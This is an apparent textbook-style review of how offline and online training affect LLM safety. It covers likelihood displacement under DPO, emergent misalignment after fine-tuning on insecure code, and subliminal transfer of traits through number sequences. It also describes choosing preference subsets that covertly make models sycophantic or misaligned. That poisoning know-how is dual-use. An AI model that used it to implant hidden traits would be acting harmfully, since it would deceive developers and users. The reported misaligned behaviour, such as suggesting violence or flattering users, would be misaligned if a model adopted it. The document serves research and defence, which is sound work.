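In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests more often. Before training, each model wrote two responses to every request in the SORRY-Bench dataset, and a judge model classified each response as a refusal or not. Refusals ranked above non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. The data was not designed to reward helpfulness.

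After DPO training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and both models showed similar drops on held-out requests. Both had refused most requests before training, so more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. DPO widened the gap between the preferred and dispreferred refusals, but the preferred refusal became less likely and harmful answers became more likely. Refusal rates still dropped when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, so a dataset with no harmful responses can make a model more harmful.

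Razin and colleagues call the fall in the preferred response's probability likelihood displacement. They reproduced it by training on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers:

| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Probability of the preferred answer | Opposing answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
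| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The cause lies in how the network represents tokens. It turns the prompt into a vector h and gives each token z a score h · W_z, where W_z is a vector belonging to that token. DPO moves h in the direction W_preferred − W_rejected, which changes the score of every other token in proportion to

W_z · (W_preferred − W_rejected).

Suppose each token's vector is a single number for how negative the word is, with Yes at −1, No at 1 and Never at 2. The difference between No and Never is 1 − 2 = −1, so each unit of training to prefer No over Never raises the score of Yes by 1 and lowers the scores of No and Never by 1 and 2. If the probabilities of Yes, No and Never start at 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10, two units of training change them to 0.76, 0.24 and 0.004. No is now 63 times as likely as Never, up from 8.5 times, so the DPO loss has improved,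 but the model now usually answers Yes. This calculation leaves out changes to the token vectors themselves, which favour the preferred token. The same kind of extrapolation found the best response in the earlier example with shared features, but here it leads to the wrong one.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the network's internal vectors over all the tokens. If s⁺ and s⁻ are the sums for the preferred and rejected responses, their similarity score is

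s⁺ · s⁻ − |s⁺|².

A higher score predicts more displacement. On UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, training on subsets with higher scores always lowered the probability of the preferred responses more. The number of edits separating two responses was not a useful predictor of this effect. Computing the score takes one pass through the dataset, so a developer can use it to filter the pairs before training.

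When Razin and colleagues trained with DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, refusal rates rose. Adding an imitation term to the loss also prevented refusal rates from dropping, but filtering raised them more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more brought the drop back, so filtering requires discarding most of the dataset.

The drop is not inevitable. In *Suan* (2026), a comparison of safety training methods on several models, DPO reached some of the best harmlessness scores, but it also led to more refusals of acceptable requests, poorer output and, again, falling probabilities for preferred responses. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, Llama had already failed to refuse about a quarter of the requests before DPO, so the training did not introduce compliance. The result is strong evidence that offline training can reinforce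 harmful behaviour, but not that it can create a kind of harm the starting model never showed.

### Over-optimization without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO shows the same rise and fall in quality as over-optimization in RLHF, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR summarization, using DPO, IPO and a related loss called SLiC, with seven penalty strengths for each.

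Runs with weak penalties usually wrote their best summaries after a quarter of the first pass through the data, then got worse as the KL divergence grew. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the win rate roughly followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b are fitted constants. The curve rises until d = e^(a/b − 1) and then falls. If a/b is 2.5, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 20. Earlier researchers had fitted the same formula to RLHF. A quadratic in d fits about as well, so the formula is weak evidence of a common cause, but the hump appears with all three losses.

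The models over-optimized partly because they exaggerated simple features of the preferred summaries. The smallest model's implicit reward depended most strongly on length, and it over-optimized almost immediately. A length penalty did not solve the problem. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimization.

Later loss functions have reduced the damage from over-optimization. χPO, described earlier, tolerates long training much better than DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) introduces SquaredPO, which resisted over-optimization better than both χPO and DPO. The chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but by less, and DPO remained slightly ahead on standard benchmarks. The failures in these experiments are bad summaries rather than dangerous acts, but they show that a model can overfit a flawed training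 signal without exploring.

### Harmful answers on unrelated topics

Supervised training can also spread harmful behaviour to subjects that the dataset never mentions. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to imitate insecure code written in response to 6,000 Python coding requests. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly.

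*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because they drew interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how widely the behaviour spread. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The result for educational code suggests that the model learned something about the intent behind the answers as well as how to write bad code.

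In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it was stronger after training on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training and found a direction associated with toxic characters. Adding this direction to the original model's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activity suppressed the misalignment.

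Such directions appear to come from pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activates similar features in open models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. So the malicious answers, though absent from the fine-tuning data, were closely related to what the model already knew. A developer who curates only the fine-tuning data doesn't control what behaviour that data will bring out.

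Online training can also produce broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues observed it after using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. When they instead used supervised training on insecure code, further training on about 200 benign examples was enough to suppress the misalignment.

The effect is also less general than early reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein replicated it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion parameters. Misalignment usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. But finding the right stopping point requires testing the model's own answers.

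Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained on the same prompts with good answers, and misalignment stayed near zero. This suggests that the bad answers cause the misalignment, rather than fine-tuning in general. They warn that reported rates depend on the questions, the judge and the scoring thresholds, and that two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in very different ways.

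Data without malicious content may have a similar effect. *Position* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 5.9% of coherent responses after training on aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. But nearly a quarter of the aesthetic model's 1,200 responses did not count as coherent, so some of its misalignment may reflect general damage to the model.

### Whether a developer can inspect the data first

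A developer can examine a fixed dataset before the model learns from it, which online training doesn't allow. A careful reader would probably notice 6,000 vulnerable programs. But Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that some traits pass to a model through data in which a reader would notice nothing.

In a typical version of their experiment, a teacher model is told to love cats and then continues sequences of numbers. A filter discards any output that contains anything but numbers, and a student model trained on the rest becomes more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. They found that misaligned behaviour could also pass from teacher to student, and called the phenomenon subliminal learning.

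Their explanation requires the teacher and student to share a starting model. Let θ₀ be the shared parameters and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's parameters after it acquires the trait. If Δ is small, the two models' outputs on any set of inputs differ by about JΔ, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. One gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by

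η · JᵀJΔ,

where η is the step size. The inner product of this step with Δ is η · |JΔ|², which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any inputs, even numbers, therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change and usually moves it closer. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the original theory assumes a single step. With a different starting model, Δ need not have the same effect on the student, so the argument gives no guarantee.

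Only a few tokens may account for most of the transfer of traits from teacher to student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarizes work by Schrodi and colleagues, who looked for positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Masking those rare tokens mostly removed the transfer.

A shared start turns out to be a strong help but not a strict requirement. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained 160-million-parameter Pythia models on number sequences and counted how often a student named the target animal with higher probability than every control student:

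| What teacher and student share | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Researchers dispute how reliable the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a model's weights. In their experiments, transfer vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when they removed that prompt. Tang, Anand and Paulo observed transfer when training all the weights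 of a small model, so LoRA is not necessary, although transfer is often weak.

The problem also affects preference data. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* presents a method for selecting the comparisons in an ordinary dataset that best agree with a chosen trait. Models trained on the selected comparisons took on that trait, and some replied in a language that the data did not contain. The same subset worked on models with different architectures. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used this method to pick subsets of a real preference dataset that made models sycophantic or misaligned. The researchers chose these subsets deliberately, so the results are better evidence about sabotage than about how often such effects occur by accident.

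Hu and colleagues also developed a method that detects such traits by searching for the written instruction that best accounts for the dataset. On number sequences from teacher models that favoured a particular animal, 18 of the 20 instructions it recovered named the right animal. It also recovered descriptions of the traits hidden in preference data. Inspecting a dataset this way can therefore reveal more than reading it, at least for traits that a short instruction can express.

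Training a student model on fresh responses would not prevent a misaligned teacher from making it misaligned. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), student models wrote all their own training responses, and a misaligned teacher only scored the tokens. The students still became misaligned, and more so than students that imitated the teacher's text. A developer therefore has to check the source of the training signal as well as the text, in both online and offline training.

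Even an imperfect audit is useful. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) annotates and compares five widely used preference datasets while keeping the training procedure fixed. If a model misbehaves, a developer can remove suspect examples, retrain and see what changes. Razin and colleagues' filter also depends on having the data before training. A developer can save the responses from an online run for later study, but they do not exist before the run, and changing one early update changes all the data that follow.

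### When staying within the data does make a learner safe

The best evidence in favour of offline training comes from simulated robots. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline algorithms on recorded behaviour, but replaced the true rewards with zeros or random numbers, or reversed their sign. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, the resulting policies often did better than the policy that had collected the data. They also kept the robot upright for longer, although none of the false rewards encouraged this. Results were similar for several algorithms on dozens of datasets.

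Pessimism explains part of this result. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a learner assumes that leaving the situations in its data brings a reward of −1 at every later step. If every recorded reward is 0, a policy that always stays within the data has a value of 0. A policy that leaves after five steps has a value of −0.9⁵ · 10, or about −5.9. The learner therefore chooses a policy that stays within the data, even though the recorded rewards give it no reason to. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct.

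How people collect data explains the rest. In one grid world, an agent has to reach a key and avoid lava. The recordings stop early when the agent touches lava, whereas an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic learner treats the end of a short recording as a move outside the data, so it prefers the long recordings, which lead to the key. All three false rewards produced the same successful policy. A learner that copied the recorded actions failed, because an action that appears in the data can still lead somewhere the data do not cover.

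Li and colleagues prove that a pessimistic learner trained with a false reward can be safe and nearly optimal if two conditions hold: the data cover the best policy, and every policy that stays within the data and does well on the false reward also does well on the true one. This guarantee depends on the data, and they caution that the bias in a dataset could also run against the user's intentions, in which case even the correct reward would not lead to the right behaviour. Broader data can make the learner less safe under a false reward, because more policies then count as staying within the data.

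Standard DPO does not have this protection. Razin and colleagues' models moved towards compliance when trained on a dataset of refusals. A learner confined to that data would have kept refusing. Offline methods with stronger pessimism, such as χPO, come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. But if a prompt resembles nothing in the dataset, every response to it is unfamiliar, and pessimism does little to help the model choose among them.

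### What a model loses by not exploring

Safety is a weaker reason to give up exploration if exploration also prevents harm. Exploration gives the model feedback on its own mistakes. A dataset of good solutions shows how to continue after a correct step, but it may contain no examples of recovery from the errors the model tends to make. If a model errs on 1% of steps, 87% of its 200-step tasks will include at least one error. In online training, such errors appear in the samples, and attempts that recover from them receive higher reward. GRPO greatly improved this kind of recovery in Lin and colleagues' test with altered digits.

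The same feedback could correct unsafe responses. If Razin and colleagues had kept generating new pairs during training, more pairs would have contained one refusal and one harmful answer as the model began to comply with harmful requests, and the judge would have marked the harmful answer as worse. Such pairs also tend to have lower similarity scores, so they cause less displacement. Razin and colleagues did not run this experiment, and it would work only if the judge recognized the harmful answers.

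Online training can also change a model less than offline training does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a larger model on a robotic task. They compared supervised training with GRPO, using a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty for GRPO, and tested how well the models kept unrelated skills they already had. When both methods performed similarly on the new task, GRPO left the old skills almost unchanged, while supervised training often damaged them.

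To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions:

| Method | Who writes the responses | Learns from wrong answers? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The current model | Yes | Little |
| Imitating the model's own correct answers | The current model | No | Little |
| Supervised training | An outside source | No | More |
| SimPO, a relative of DPO | Outside sources | Yes | More |

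Forgetting depended on the source of the responses rather than on whether the model learned from wrong answers. It also closely followed the forward KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task, which accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models.

Training a model on its own correct answers keeps it close to where it started. Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 20% of the time. Keeping all of its correct answers in their original proportions and removing the wrong ones gives a reverse KL divergence from the starting model of log(1/0.2) = 1.6. Always giving one demonstrated answer that had a probability of 0.1% gives log(1/0.001) = 6.9. Both policies are always right, but the second has moved much further. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under some conditions, that policy-gradient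 training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model. The forward KL predicted forgetting better than the reverse KL used in their proof, but the reverse KL still accounted for 93% of the variation in the image experiment.

Training on fixed data can achieve the same thing if the data have the right distribution. In the image experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to minimize the KL divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Training on responses from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's results. The study used fairly small models and measured retained skills rather than safety in general. Staying close to the original model does not rule out reward hacking, since the nearest policy with full reward may be one that cheats. Still, the study contradicts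 the assumption that a model trained without exploration necessarily stays closer to its original behaviour.

Training without exploration also doesn't prevent the model from encountering new situations after deployment. Users write prompts that no dataset contains, and agents with tools reach states that nobody recorded. The deployed model samples responses just as it would in online training. If it gives a harmful response once in a million attempts, it will give that response about 100 times in 100 million. An offline-trained model may first produce it for a user, whereas online training with a good reward and a secure sandbox gives developers a chance to find and penalize it earlier.
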